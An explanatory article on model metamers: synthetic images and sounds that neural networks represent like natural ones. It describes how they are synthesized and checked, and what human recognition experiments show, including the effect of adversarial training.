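# Model metamers: do people recognize stimuli that a neural network represents as identical?

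## What is a model metamer, and why show it to people?

A model metamer is a synthetic image or sound that produces nearly the same internal response in an artificial neural network as a natural image or sound does. An artificial neural network is a program in which layers of simple units pass numbers forward from the input to an answer. Engineers train the network on examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them, until its answers are mostly right. Neuroscientists also use some of these networks as working models of human sight and hearing, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the differences between stimuli that have little effect on a network are the same ones that people ignore. To test this, an experimenter can present a network's model metamers to people and ask what they see or hear.

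In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers from some forty networks for vision and hearing and tested whether people could recognize them. People almost never recognized metamers made from the late layers of standard networks. Most of the images looked like visual noise and most of the sounds like hiss, yet the networks confidently gave them the correct label, such as "bear" or a particular spoken word.

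### Metamers in human perception

The word "metamer" comes from the study of colour, where metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation to Isaac Newton, who noted that a mixture of wavelengths can give the same colour as a single wavelength, and the word to a 1919 chapter by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald.

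Different lights can look the same because the eye reduces each light to three numbers. A full description of a light is a long list, *x*, of its power at every wavelength. The eye reduces that list to one response for each type of cone, the receptor cells that serve colour vision. In slides for the Krell Institute, Feather writes this reduction as *r* = *Bx*, where *B* holds the sensitivity of each cone type at each wavelength and *r* is the three responses. Two lights *x* and *x′* look the same when *Bx* = *Bx′*. If the list covers 31 wavelengths, a match requires only three equations to hold, which leaves 28 independent ways to change a light without changing the cone responses. Colour screens depend on this. A screen imitates the yellow of a lemon with red, green and blue light, and its spectrum need not resemble the lemon's.

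Researchers inferred from colour matches that vision projects light onto three dimensions. Broderick and colleagues recount that this was more than a century before physiologists found the three classes of cone. Colour matches show which differences between lights the eye discards, but they do not predict how different two lights will look when they fail to match.

The visual system also discards spatial detail, and more of it away from the centre of gaze. The most familiar symptom is crowding. A person who looks steadily at a cross can name a lone letter A off to one side, but not when other letters closely surround it. According to *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*, people may instead see an A in the wrong place, or letter-like shapes with parts from several letters. They can recognize the A again once its neighbours are farther from it than roughly 0.4 to 0.5 times its distance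 from the centre of gaze. Anderson, Dakin and colleagues (2012), in *The Neural Correlates of Crowding-Induced Changes in Appearance*, used something close to a metamer in the strict sense. They surrounded a patch of noise with four striped patches, and in peripheral vision the noise looked striped too, indistinguishable from its neighbours.

One explanation is that peripheral vision keeps local averages of image features but loses their exact arrangement. Freeman and Simoncelli (2010) built a model on this idea in *Metamers of the ventral stream*. The model computes texture statistics, which describe how the outputs of edge-detecting filters vary together, and averages them over regions that grow with distance from the centre of gaze. When several letters fall within one region, no single letter can be identified from the averages, so images synthesized to have the same averages as a crowded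 group of letters show jumbled, unidentifiable shapes.

The same model can be used to estimate how coarsely human vision averages. A region's scale is its diameter divided by its distance from the centre of gaze. At a small scale the synthesized image stays close to the photograph, and at a large scale the periphery becomes texture. The largest scale at which people still cannot tell the images apart provides the estimate. Freeman and Simoncelli found it to be about 0.5, which matched how receptive fields (the patches of the visual field to which single neurons respond) grow with distance from the centre of gaze in V2, the second area of the visual cortex. V2 was also a plausible place to find such a representation because most of its cells respond more strongly to naturalistic textures than to noise with the same spectrum, according to *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically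 Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*.

Observers in that experiment compared synthesized images only with each other and never saw the original photographs. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, showed observers three images in succession and asked them to pick the odd one out. On some trials, they had to tell a photograph from its synthesized counterpart, and at a scale of 0.5 they did so easily. The critical scale averaged 0.36 for photographs full of texture, such as grass, gravel or fur, and 0.22 for scenes with faces, text or buildings. The 0.22 figure is an extrapolation, because the software could not reliably make images at scales below 0.25. So the earlier result does not mean that the V2-scale images match real scenes, although people have read it that way. *The Visual N1 Is Sensitive to Deviations from Natural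 Texture Appearance*, for instance, describes them as indistinguishable from the originals.

Broderick and colleagues found the same effect with a simpler model, which averages only brightness and the energy of edges at different sizes and orientations. Its critical scale was about 0.065 when people compared a synthesized image with the photograph, and about 0.25 when they compared two images synthesized from different samples of noise. Part of the reason is that two synthetic images can look alike because they are featureless in the same way, just as two samples of white noise can differ in every pixel and still look alike to a person.

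Colour metamers revealed how many kinds of sensor the eye has. Metamers in peripheral vision support the idea that vision averages features over regions that grow with distance from the centre of gaze. However, the size of those regions is less certain than it seemed in 2011, when Freeman and Simoncelli published the full experiment.

### Stages, activations and invariance

To recognize an object, a system must discard a lot of information. Freeman and Ziemba (2011), in *Unwrapping the Ventral Stream*, give the example of someone picking up an apple from a table. The apple's position and size in the visual field change, but it is obviously the same apple. A system that recognizes it must be selective, keeping what identifies the object, and invariant, ignoring variation that does not matter. Here, an invariance is a change to the input that leaves a system's representation at a given stage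 unchanged.

The input to a neural network is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the successive pressure values of a sound. In a typical vision network, the first layer computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, replaces negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does much the same to them, and so on. A stage is a layer, or a block of several layers, whose output researchers read out. The numbers that a stage's units produce for a given input are its activations. Early stages are near the input and late stages are near the output, where a network trained to classify has one score for each category.

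Many of these operations lose information. For example, a unit that adds two pixel values outputs 8 for 3 and 5, and also for 4 and 4. If every other unit in that stage also gives the same output for both pairs, later stages cannot recover the difference.

In a feedforward network, the activations of each stage depend only on those of the stage before. If *h*ₖ(*x*) denotes the activations of stage *k* for input *x*, then *h*ₖ₊₁(*x*) = *f*(*h*ₖ(*x*)) for some fixed function *f*. So if *h*ₖ(*x*) = *h*ₖ(*x′*), then *h*ₖ₊₁(*x*) = *h*ₖ₊₁(*x′*), and the two inputs also match at every later stage, including the final decision. They need not match at earlier stages, and usually do not. The network's invariance can therefore grow from one stage to the next but cannot shrink.

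Broderick and colleagues apply the same principle to the eye and brain, using its name from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Lights that cause identical cone responses must look identical, because the brain has no other access to them. This holds even with feedback from later brain areas, provided that the feedback brings no extra information about the current stimulus. Some artificial networks have connections that carry values around a block of layers and add them back in afterwards, so a match inside the block does not guarantee a match after it. Feather and colleagues therefore made metamers only at stages where all such branches have rejoined.

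Invariance can be useful. A network that recognizes words should ignore who is speaking, and one that recognizes objects should ignore the direction of the light. Training a network to recognize things plausibly produces these invariances, which is one reason neuroscientists first became interested in such networks. But the training examples only show that the network ignores enough to get the right answers on natural photographs or recordings, not what else it ignores.

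### The four sets of stimuli

A model metamer is defined relative to a natural image or sound, called the reference stimulus, and a stage *k* of the network. It is a different stimulus *x′* whose activations *h*ₖ(*x′*) nearly equal those of the reference. (Some papers call it an "identically represented input".) Feather and colleagues make one by starting from noise and changing it gradually until the activations match, leaving the network unchanged. In principle, the metamer shares with the reference only what stage *k* preserves, so anything that looks or sounds wrong about it reflects information the network had discarded by that stage.

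This way of comparing networks with people appeared in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019). *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) has since extended the method beyond sight and hearing to networks whose inputs are points joined by links. The comparison with people, however, requires stimuli that people can perceive. Its logic depends on four sets, each defined relative to one reference stimulus, such as a photograph of a bear.

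| Set | A stimulus belongs to the set if |
|---|---|
| Human class | people put it in the same category as the reference |
| Human metamers | people cannot distinguish it from the reference |
| Network class | the network puts it in the same category as the reference |
| Model metamers of stage *k* | its activations at stage *k* match those of the reference |

Some of these sets necessarily contain others. The human class contains the human metamers, because a person who can't tell two pictures apart will give both the same name. The network class contains the model metamers, because a match at stage *k* carries through to the decision. A match at one stage also carries through to every later stage, so the set of model metamers can only grow from one stage to the next. Networks that don't classify have no network class, but they still have model metamers, so the test applies to them too.

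The human sets need not bear any relation to the network's. But if a network reproduces the part of human vision that recognizes objects, two images that it represents identically should also be identical in the human representations that produce the answer, and people should name both images the same way. The prediction is therefore that every model metamer, from every stage, should fall inside the human class.

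The test is hard to pass because it requires people to recognize every metamer. One metamer of a bear that people reliably fail to recognize as a bear is a counterexample, and recognizing one metamer doesn't show that people would recognize the others in a very large set.

Metamers can also help locate where a network diverges from human perception. Researchers already knew that networks make mistakes where people do not, for instance when an image is noisy or slightly shifted. Those comparisons use only the network's final decision, so they cannot show which stage causes the problem. Metamers can be generated for each stage separately. If people recognize the third stage's metamers but not the fourth's, the fourth stage has introduced an invariance that people lack.

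Early stages of most networks discard little information, so their metamers look almost exactly like the reference image and people recognize them easily. If a late-stage metamer looked plainly different from a reference photograph of a bear and people still recognized the bear, that would be much stronger evidence that the network discards what people ignore.

### Why the test asks for recognition

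The classical test for a metamer is to present two stimuli side by side and ask people whether they are the same. Feather and colleagues decided against this test. A person can use any difference to tell two sounds apart, such as the pitch of the voice, an echo, or a click at the end. Most of the networks, however, learned a single task. A network that identifies words doesn't need the speaker's identity and may discard it entirely, so a metamer of the word "water" might be in a different voice. A listener would say that the two recordings differ, and that answer would count against the network even though it had discarded information that a word recognizer should discard.

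Asking which word the listener hears avoids the problem. The classical test requires every model metamer to also be a human metamer. The recognition test requires only that people put it in the same class as the original, and that class is larger than the set of human metamers. A network can therefore fail the classical test and still pass the recognition test. Failing the recognition test is more serious because it implies failing the classical test too, since a person who cannot recognize a bear in the metamer can certainly tell it from the photograph of a bear.

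Testing recognition also avoids the problem that Wallis and colleagues found in the work on peripheral vision. Late-stage metamers often look like noise, and people might well be unable to tell two of them apart. A network could therefore pass a test that compared synthetic images only with each other, even if its metamers showed nothing recognizable. In a recognition test, the person sees one stimulus at a time and has to match it to a category learned from the real world, so they could label an unrecognizable metamer correctly only by guessing.

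In their image experiments, Feather and colleagues showed participants a picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and participants then clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a bear or a clock. In the sound experiments, participants heard a two-second clip of speech and typed the word in the middle of it, choosing from a list of 793. Human recognizability is the share of trials on which people assign a metamer to the class of its reference stimulus.

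Someone guessing would be right on about 6 percent of the images and about 0.1 percent of the words. In earlier laboratory sessions with the same tasks, people given natural stimuli were right on about 89 percent of the images and 86 percent of the words. The closer people's scores on a network's metamers come to their scores on natural stimuli, the better the network does on the test.

The measure is coarse in a way that favours the network. With only 16 categories, a vague dark shape on a pale ground may be enough to separate a bear from a bicycle. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that people can score above chance on severely distorted images, so an image score well above the chance level of about 6 percent does not rule out severe distortion. This is much less of a problem in the word task, which has 793 possible answers. Feather and colleagues suggest that later work could combine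 recognition with the classical same-or-different test, to separate metamers that people recognize despite visible changes from those that people cannot distinguish from the reference.

### A necessary condition

Recognizable metamers are necessary but not sufficient for a network to have human invariances. People should be able to ignore whatever the network ignores, but the test does not require the network to ignore everything that people ignore. A network could change its answer whenever an image moves by a few pixels, which no person would do, and still pass, because the test only uses stimuli that the network represents alike. A network that merely copied its input would pass perfectly, even though it could not recognize anything.

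The missing half of the comparison requires a different kind of stimulus, and the best-known kind is the adversarial example. This is an input changed so slightly that people see or hear no difference, yet the network's decision changes. For example, adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to a photograph of a cat can change the network's answer to "oven", even though the photograph looks the same to people.

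In terms of the four sets, an adversarial example is a human metamer of the reference that lies outside the network class, which shows that the network is sensitive to something people ignore. An unrecognizable model metamer matches the reference inside the network but lies outside the human class, so the network is insensitive to something people notice. A network can have either fault without the other, so fixing one need not fix the other.

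A single image can be both an adversarial example and a model metamer. Some researchers take a picture of one class, say a cat, and add a small perturbation until the activations at some stage of the network match those of a picture of another class, say a dog. People still see the cat, so the result is an adversarial example relative to the cat picture and a metamer of the dog picture that nobody would recognize as a dog. This kind of metamer is built to mislead, by starting from a cat and staying close to it. Feather and colleagues start from noise, which favours no category, and nothing in their procedure steers the stimulus towards being unrecognizable to people.

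## How is a model metamer made and checked?

An experimenter can use algebra to compute a metamer for a simple enough system. The *Conceptual Introduction* in the documentation for plenoptic, a software library that synthesizes such stimuli, uses the eye's cones as an example. Cone responses are weighted sums, so linear algebra yields a second light that produces the same responses as the first. This method doesn't work for a deep network, which alternates weighted sums with nonlinear operations over many layers. Feather and colleagues therefore start from noise and search for a metamer in thousands of small steps.

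### A search with two inputs

As a made-up example of the search, suppose a stage has a single unit that adds its two inputs, *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the reference stimulus is (3, 1). The reference gives an activation of 4, so any other pair of numbers that adds up to 4 is a metamer. If the starting noise is (−1, 0.6), its activation is −0.4, which is 4.4 too low.

The search uses gradient descent. At each step, a program calculates how a small change in each input value would change the mismatch, then moves all the values a short distance in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest. Here, both values rise equally because each affects the sum equally. Once each has risen by 2.2, the input is (1.2, 2.8), the sum is 4, and the mismatch is zero.

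| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Sum | Difference (*x*₁ − *x*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Starting noise | −1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Metamer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4 | −1.6 |

The metamer has the same sum as the reference and the same difference as the noise. The difference stayed at −1.6 instead of moving towards 2, because changing the difference alone doesn't affect the unit's activation.

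The same is true of any stage that computes only weighted sums. If *x* is the reference and *x*₀ is the starting noise, gradient descent ends at

*x′* = *Px* + (*I* − *P*)*x*₀

where *P* keeps the part of an input that affects the activations and *I* − *P* keeps the rest. In the example, *Px* is (2, 2) and (*I* − *P*)*x*₀ is (−0.8, 0.8), which add up to (1.2, 2.8). For a light described at 31 wavelengths, three dimensions would come from the reference and 28 from the noise.

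If the stage had a second unit that computed *x*₁ − *x*₂, only (3, 1) would match both activations, and none of the noise would remain. Early stages of a network are closer to this case, so their metamers resemble the reference.

In a real network, the directions that don't change a stage's activations depend on the current input, so no single *P* describes them and the noise isn't preserved exactly. But the gradient is still zero along any such direction, so the search can't correct an error there, even one that would be obvious to a person.

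### From noise to a match

The full procedure works the same way with far more numbers. Feather and colleagues first feed the reference stimulus to the network and record *A*, the activation of every unit at the chosen stage. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same filters across the image, *A* includes each filter's output at every position.

To generate the noise for an image, they then draw each pixel value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives a mid-grey square with a faint speckle. For sounds, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is one ten-millionth, which is close to silence. Noise this faint would hardly obscure a picture of a bear or a spoken word, so if people can't recognize a finished metamer, the reason must mostly be what the search added to the noise or failed to add.

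The network's activations for the current stimulus are *A′*. The search tries to reduce a single number, the loss:

‖*A* − *A′*‖ / ‖*A*‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a stage has two units, with activations (3, 4) for the reference and (3.1, 3.9) for the metamer. The difference has a length of about 0.141 and the reference activations have a length of 5, so the loss is about 0.028. Dividing by ‖*A*‖ puts stages with large and small activations on the same scale. A stimulus that produced no activation would have a loss of 1.

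The program calculates how each pixel affects the loss by working backwards through the network from the matched stage to the input. Engineers use the same calculation, backpropagation, to train networks by adjusting their weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead.

The gradient has to be calculated with respect to the stimulus that a person will see or hear. The vision networks rescale each colour channel before the first layer, so the gradient passes through that rescaling too. The audio networks first convert the sound wave into a cochleagram, a time-frequency picture computed with filters modelled on the human ear. The search changes the sound wave, not the cochleagram, so an experimenter can play the result to a listener.

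Each metamer takes 24,000 steps. The L2 norm of a step (its Euclidean length across all input values) cannot exceed 1 at first, and this limit halves after every 3,000 steps, so it is 1/128 for the last 3,000. Even the longest steps change an image very little. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, has 150,528 values. A step of length 1 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.0026, less than one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

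Long steps approach the metamer quickly but can overshoot it. In the two-input example, the starting noise is about 3.11 away from the metamer. Three steps of length 1 leave a gap of 0.11, and a fourth would go well past the metamer. Shorter steps late in the search allow a closer match.

### Silent units and side branches

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the operation that replaces a unit's negative weighted sums with zero, can stall the search. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for the reference, but the starting noise gives it a weighted sum of −2 and therefore an activation of 0. A slightly different input might raise the weighted sum to −1.9, but the activation would still be 0. The gradient through that unit is therefore zero, so it can't guide the search toward a higher weighted sum.

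Feather and colleagues found that activations just after a ReLU were hard to match because the initial noise left many units at zero. They therefore compute the gradient as if the ReLU at the matched stage had a slope of 1 everywhere. If a unit has a weighted sum of −2 and a target activation of 5, the shortfall of 5 then pushes the sum up through zero towards 5. ReLUs at earlier layers keep their true slope.

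This change affects how the search moves but not what counts as a match, because the program still computes the activations with the ordinary ReLU. If the reference activation is also 0, there is no shortfall to correct, and the weighted sum can stay at −2 or take any other negative value. This is a real invariance of the network, since later layers receive only the 0.

Residual networks need a different precaution because a side branch carries values around a block of layers. If one stimulus sends −1 into a block and another sends −3, a ReLU at the start of the block turns both values into 0, so the activations there match exactly. But the side branch still carries −1 and −3, so the activations differ again when the branches rejoin. Feather and colleagues therefore match activations only after the branches have rejoined.

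### Where the method came from

Most of this procedure is older than its use in testing models of perception. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) studied how much of a photograph one could reconstruct from a network's activations alone. They also started from random noise and used gradient descent to match the activations of a chosen layer. Their loss was the square of the one above, so the same stimuli minimize both. They note that researchers had proposed similar algorithms for earlier neural networks and cite a 1986 paper by R. J. Williams for the basic formulation.

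They added a regularizer, a term in the objective that favours stimuli with some further property. In full, they minimized

‖*A* − *A′*‖² / ‖*A*‖² + *λR*(*x*)

where *R*(*x*) is large for images that look unnatural and *λ* sets how much that matters. One part of *R* penalized extreme pixel values, and another penalized differences between neighbouring pixels, which made the image smoother. The activations of a late layer may contain little about fine detail, and Mahendran and Vedaldi used the regularizer to fill in some of what was missing.

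They applied the method to each of 20 layers of a network close to AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognizable as the original photograph, though they became blurrier with depth. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the last layers showed several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. When they made the regularizer much weaker, the activations still matched those of the original very closely, but the images barely resembled natural images.

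That last result is an early hint of the unrecognizable metamers, although Mahendran and Vedaldi did not test whether people could recognize their images. It also shows why Feather and colleagues leave the regularizer out of their main procedure. If a smoothness term makes a metamer look more like a bear, the improvement comes from the term and not from anything the network preserved. Mahendran and Vedaldi also chose the regularizer's strength for each layer partly by eye, to get visually meaningful images. That is reasonable for a visualization, but in a test of recognizability it would bias the stimuli toward being recognizable. Added terms can also be used for other purposes. In *Biasing optimization to find more informative model metamers*, Broderick, Herrera-Esposito and colleagues use them to find metamers of a single model that look different from one another.

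In 2019, Feather and colleagues made metamers by the same kind of search, gradient descent on a noise signal. Their 2023 paper cites that work as the source of the altered ReLU gradient.

Different versions of gradient descent can reach different metamers from the same noise. Suppose a stage outputs 2*x*₁ + *x*₂. Plain gradient descent changes *x*₁ twice as much as *x*₂, because *x*₁ has twice the effect. This leaves *x*₁ − 2*x*₂, a combination that doesn't affect the output, at its starting value. A version that evens out the two steps changes that combination too. Both versions reach a correct match, but with different values of *x*₁ and *x*₂.

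### How close is close enough?

The search gets close to the reference activations but never reproduces them exactly. Feather and colleagues therefore require each stimulus to meet two conditions, one on its activations at the matched stage and one on the network's answer, before they show or play it to anyone.

For the first condition, they compare the two sets of activations in three ways. One is the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

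SNR = 10 log₁₀ [ Σ*x*² / Σ(*x* − *y*)² ]

In this formula, *x* stands for the reference activations and *y* for those of the metamer. If *x* is (3, 4) and *y* is (3.1, 3.9), the sum of squares of *x* is 25 and the squared error is 0.02. Their ratio is 1,250, or about 31 dB. The SNR equals −20 log₁₀ of the loss, so every additional 20 dB means a mismatch ten times smaller.

The other measures are correlations across the units of the stage. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of activations follow a straight line, and Feather and colleagues use its square. The Spearman correlation measures how well the units keep their rank order from least to most active. Two invented cases show why one measure is not enough.

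| Reference activations | Metamer activations | Spearman | Pearson, squared | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (2, 4, 6) | 1 | 1 | 0 dB |
| (100, 1, 2, 3) | (100, 3, 2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.999 | 31 dB |

In the first case, every activation is twice what it should be, so both correlations are perfect and only the SNR shows the error. In the second case, one very active unit dominates the SNR and the Pearson correlation, and only the Spearman correlation shows that the three quieter units are in the wrong order.

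These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison, because some units respond strongly to almost any photograph, so two unrelated photographs can produce fairly similar activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi pointed out that a distance of 0.1 is large if all images give nearly the same activations and negligible if the activations are far apart. They therefore divided each error by the average distance between the activations of their 100 test images. On that scale, the average error at the last layer was 8.5 percent with their preferred regularizer and 5.3 percent with a weaker one.

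Feather and colleagues compare each metamer with a whole distribution instead of an average. They pick 1,000,000 random pairs of natural images or sounds from the training data and compute the three measures for each pair. This gives a null distribution for each measure, the range of values to expect from unmatched stimuli. They discard a metamer unless it falls outside the null distribution on all three measures. The exception is HMAX, an older model of the visual system, for which they use only the SNR.

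A match at one stage is guaranteed to carry through to all later stages only if the activations are equal. Even a match that passes is imperfect, and later layers can amplify a small difference, as adversarial examples demonstrate. The second condition guards against this by requiring the network to classify the metamer the same way as the reference. Images have 16 possible categories. Sounds have 794 possible labels, which are the 793 words that listeners choose from and a "null" label.

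Some networks were trained without category labels and so do not classify anything. For these, Feather and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of the network to apply the same condition. Very few stimuli met the first condition and failed the second, so they suggest that later studies could leave out the second. As the theory predicts, metamers of an early stage of CochCNN9, an audio network with nine stages, also matched the reference's activations at a late stage, while metamers of a late stage generally differed from the reference at earlier stages.

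The conditions do exclude stimuli. When Feather and colleagues tried a strong smoothness term on AlexNet, only 2 of the 400 metamers from its first ReLU stage passed. But the first condition only sets a minimum, and a stimulus that is far more similar to the reference than any random pair is can still differ from it measurably. Someone could therefore suspect that people fail to recognize late-stage metamers because the search failed, rather than because the network has invariances that people lack.

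In 2023, Feather and colleagues checked whether poor matches explained why people failed to recognize metamers. The matches were generally good, with correlations close to 1, and the remaining variation in quality did not predict which metamers people could recognize. If poor matches were responsible, the better-matched metamers should have been easier to recognize.

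## Does adversarial training make metamers recognizable?

Adversarial training usually makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognize. It did so in 13 of the 14 comparisons Feather and colleagues made between an adversarially trained network and a standard one. But people still failed to recognize many late-stage metamers, and for one audio network the gain was small or absent without a specific change to the training. Engineers developed the method to defend networks against adversarial examples, and it was not obvious beforehand that it would affect metamers.

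### How the training works

A network ordinarily learns by reducing a loss, which here is a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. If *θ* stands for the network's weights, *x* for a training image and *y* for its label, ordinary training looks for

min over *θ* of E[ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) ]

where E is the average over training examples. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that any small change to the image could cause:

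min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *δ* is a perturbation added to the image, and *ε*, the perturbation size, is the largest change allowed. This way of writing the problem comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

The formula contains two searches, one inside the other. Like the search for a metamer, the inner search keeps the weights fixed and follows a gradient to change the input. It starts near the training image and takes steps that raise the loss. If a step goes beyond *ε*, the program moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. The outer search then updates the weights as in ordinary training, using the perturbed image and the original label. The old perturbation may no longer mislead the updated network, so the inner search has to find a new one the next time.

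Suppose a classifier computes 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ and outputs "bear" if the result is positive and "clock" if it is negative. The input (0.2, −0.1) scores 0.2, so the classifier outputs "bear". The worst perturbation of a given size depends on whether we measure size by the L2 norm or the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one value.

| Perturbation of size 0.1 | Change to (*x*₁, *x*₂) | New score | Answer |
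|---|---|---|---|
| Worst under L2 | (−0.06, −0.08) | −0.3 | clock |
| Worst under L-infinity | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.5 | clock |
| Another direction, same L2 length | (0.08, −0.06) | 0.2 | bear |

The perturbation in the last row is as long as the one in the first but doesn't change the score. Few directions have so little effect when there are only two inputs, but nearly all do with the 150,528 values of a typical colour image. If the score is a weighted sum, a random perturbation typically has about 1/388 of the effect of the worst one of the same L2 length, where 388 is the square root of the number of values. Deep networks don't compute simple weighted sums, but adding random noise to training images is a poor defence against adversarial examples for the same reason.

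The inner search isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested it on several images, starting from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that much worse perturbations are rare, or at least hard to find by following gradients. Even so, their best network for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified only 46 percent of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Adversarial training also tends to slightly lower a network's accuracy on unperturbed images.

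### Why the effect on metamers was hard to predict

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint perturbations, as people do. But the network may still have invariances that people lack, and these make its metamers unrecognizable to people.

Suppose a network recognizes bears by the texture of brown fur and discards the animal's outline. Adversarial training could teach it to keep classifying a photograph as a bear when someone adds a faint pattern to it. But a plain patch of brown fur might still produce the same late-stage activations as the bear, and people would not call it a bear. The training might even have made metamers less recognizable, since a stage can resist perturbations by discarding more of its input.

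Another reason for doubt is that adversarial training perturbs natural images only slightly, while metamer synthesis starts much further away, from grey noise. Feather and colleagues used an L2 perturbation of size 3. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by about 0.008, or two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. If the values in a photograph typically differ from mid-grey by 0.2, the photograph is about 78 units from a plain grey square, or 26 times the perturbation size. The formula doesn't directly control how the network behaves that far from its training images.

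Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), however, proposed in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that adversarial training constrains which features a network can learn. Standard networks seem to rely partly on patterns that predict the label but that people don't use or even notice. If a tiny perturbation can reverse such a pattern, the network can't rely on it during adversarial training and has to use features that are harder to disrupt. Those features may be closer to the ones people use. Engstrom and colleagues compare adversarial training to convolutional layers, which engineers introduced to build in another human invariance, to the position of an object.

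This argument makes it plausible that the network would use more human-like features, but only an experiment could show whether it would keep everything people need to recognize an object.

### Reconstructions judged by eye

Engstrom and colleagues ran an early version of the experiment without human participants. They trained one ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, in the standard way and another adversarially with L2 perturbations. Their main results used Restricted ImageNet, a collection of photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They then changed a source photograph, without using a regularizer, until its activations at the second-to-last layer nearly matched those of a target photograph.

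With the standard network, the resulting image usually still looked like the source rather than the target, even though its activations nearly matched the target's. With the adversarially trained network, the resulting image looked like the target in its main features, although not in every detail. This was true for different source images and when the search began from noise, as it does for the metamers in the human experiments. It was also true for targets from classes that were absent from the training data.

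They also limited how far the search could move from the source. For the standard network, the search came close to the target's activations within a short distance. For the adversarially trained network, it couldn't match the target closely until the limit was much larger than the *ε* used in training. So the training affected the network well beyond the small region around each image that the training perturbations covered.

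The metamers of standard networks may look like noise partly because a small change to the input can produce almost any activations. A search that starts from noise can then find a match while the image is still mostly noise. In an adversarially trained network, the search has to change the image much more, though that alone doesn't guarantee that the result will be recognizable.

The researchers picked the photographs in these demonstrations at random from the test set, so the examples weren't cherry-picked. But they judged the results by eye, knowing what each target was. It is much easier to see a dog in a blurred image when the original is next to it than to name the image without help. They also used only one late layer, so their results can't show where in the network the improvement begins.

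### Tests with people on images

Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained vision networks with the 16-category task. Three were versions of ResNet50, each trained with a different perturbation: L2 of size 3, L-infinity of size 4/255, or L-infinity of size 8/255. Two were versions of AlexNet, one trained with L2 perturbations of size 3 and the other with L-infinity perturbations of size 8/255. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows every value in the image to change by up to eight levels.

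Each architecture had 20 participants. Every participant saw 400 images, each made from a different photograph, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering the original photograph or a clearer metamer of it from another stage.

They also trained control networks on random perturbations, which were the same size as the adversarial ones but did not target the network's weaknesses. These controls tested whether any benefit came simply from training on degraded images, which could make a network less dependent on fine detail.

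In all five cases, people recognized metamers from the adversarially trained network better than those from the standard network. Training on random perturbations did not bring the same benefit. The table gives the size of each difference as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Adversarially trained network | Compared with standard training | Compared with random perturbations |
|---|---|---|
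| ResNet50, L2, *ε* = 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, L-infinity, *ε* = 4/255 | 0.95 | no matched control |
| ResNet50, L-infinity, *ε* = 8/255 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet, L2, *ε* = 3 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| AlexNet, L-infinity, *ε* = 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The table reports partial eta squared, which is the variation due to the difference between two networks, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation in this difference from person to person. With 20 participants and two networks, it equals *F*/(*F* + 19), where *F* is the usual statistic from an analysis of variance. The values show that the benefit was very consistent across people, but not how many more metamers they recognized. If every participant recognized exactly one more metamer from the first network than from the second, the value would be 1. A value of 0.98 therefore doesn't mean that people recognized 98 percent of the metamers,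 or 98 percent more of them.

A separate experiment with AlexNet gives a better sense of the size of the gain. Metamers from the last of eight stages in an adversarially trained network were about as recognizable as metamers from the third stage of a network trained on random perturbations. People did no better than chance on metamers from the last stage of the network trained on random perturbations.

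In the same experiment, recognizability also varied widely between images. Feather and colleagues used the responses of half of the 40 participants to pick out the 50 most and 50 least recognizable metamers, and the other half also did much better on the most recognizable ones. For some last-stage metamers of the adversarially trained network, every participant chose the right category, and for others nobody did, although everyone had recognized the photographs they came from. Adversarial training therefore makes some metamers recognizable but not others, so the network still fails the test.

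People recognized late-stage metamers from all of the vision networks far less often than they recognized natural images. The 16-category task understates this gap, because guessing raises scores more for metamers than for natural images, which people usually recognize without guessing.

Smoother metamers, with less of the fine speckle that hides objects, may explain some of the improvement from adversarial training, but probably not all of it. When the researchers added a smoothness regularizer to the synthesis for standard AlexNet, recognition improved less than it did with adversarial training.

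### Waveforms and cochleagrams

The audio networks start with a fixed stage that turns the sound wave into a cochleagram, and only the later stages learn. Adversarial training can perturb either the waveform or the cochleagram. Feather and colleagues tried both in two networks, CochCNN9 and CochResNet50, the second of which combines a cochleagram with the ResNet50 architecture. As before, 20 people took part in each experiment, and each heard only one version of any clip.

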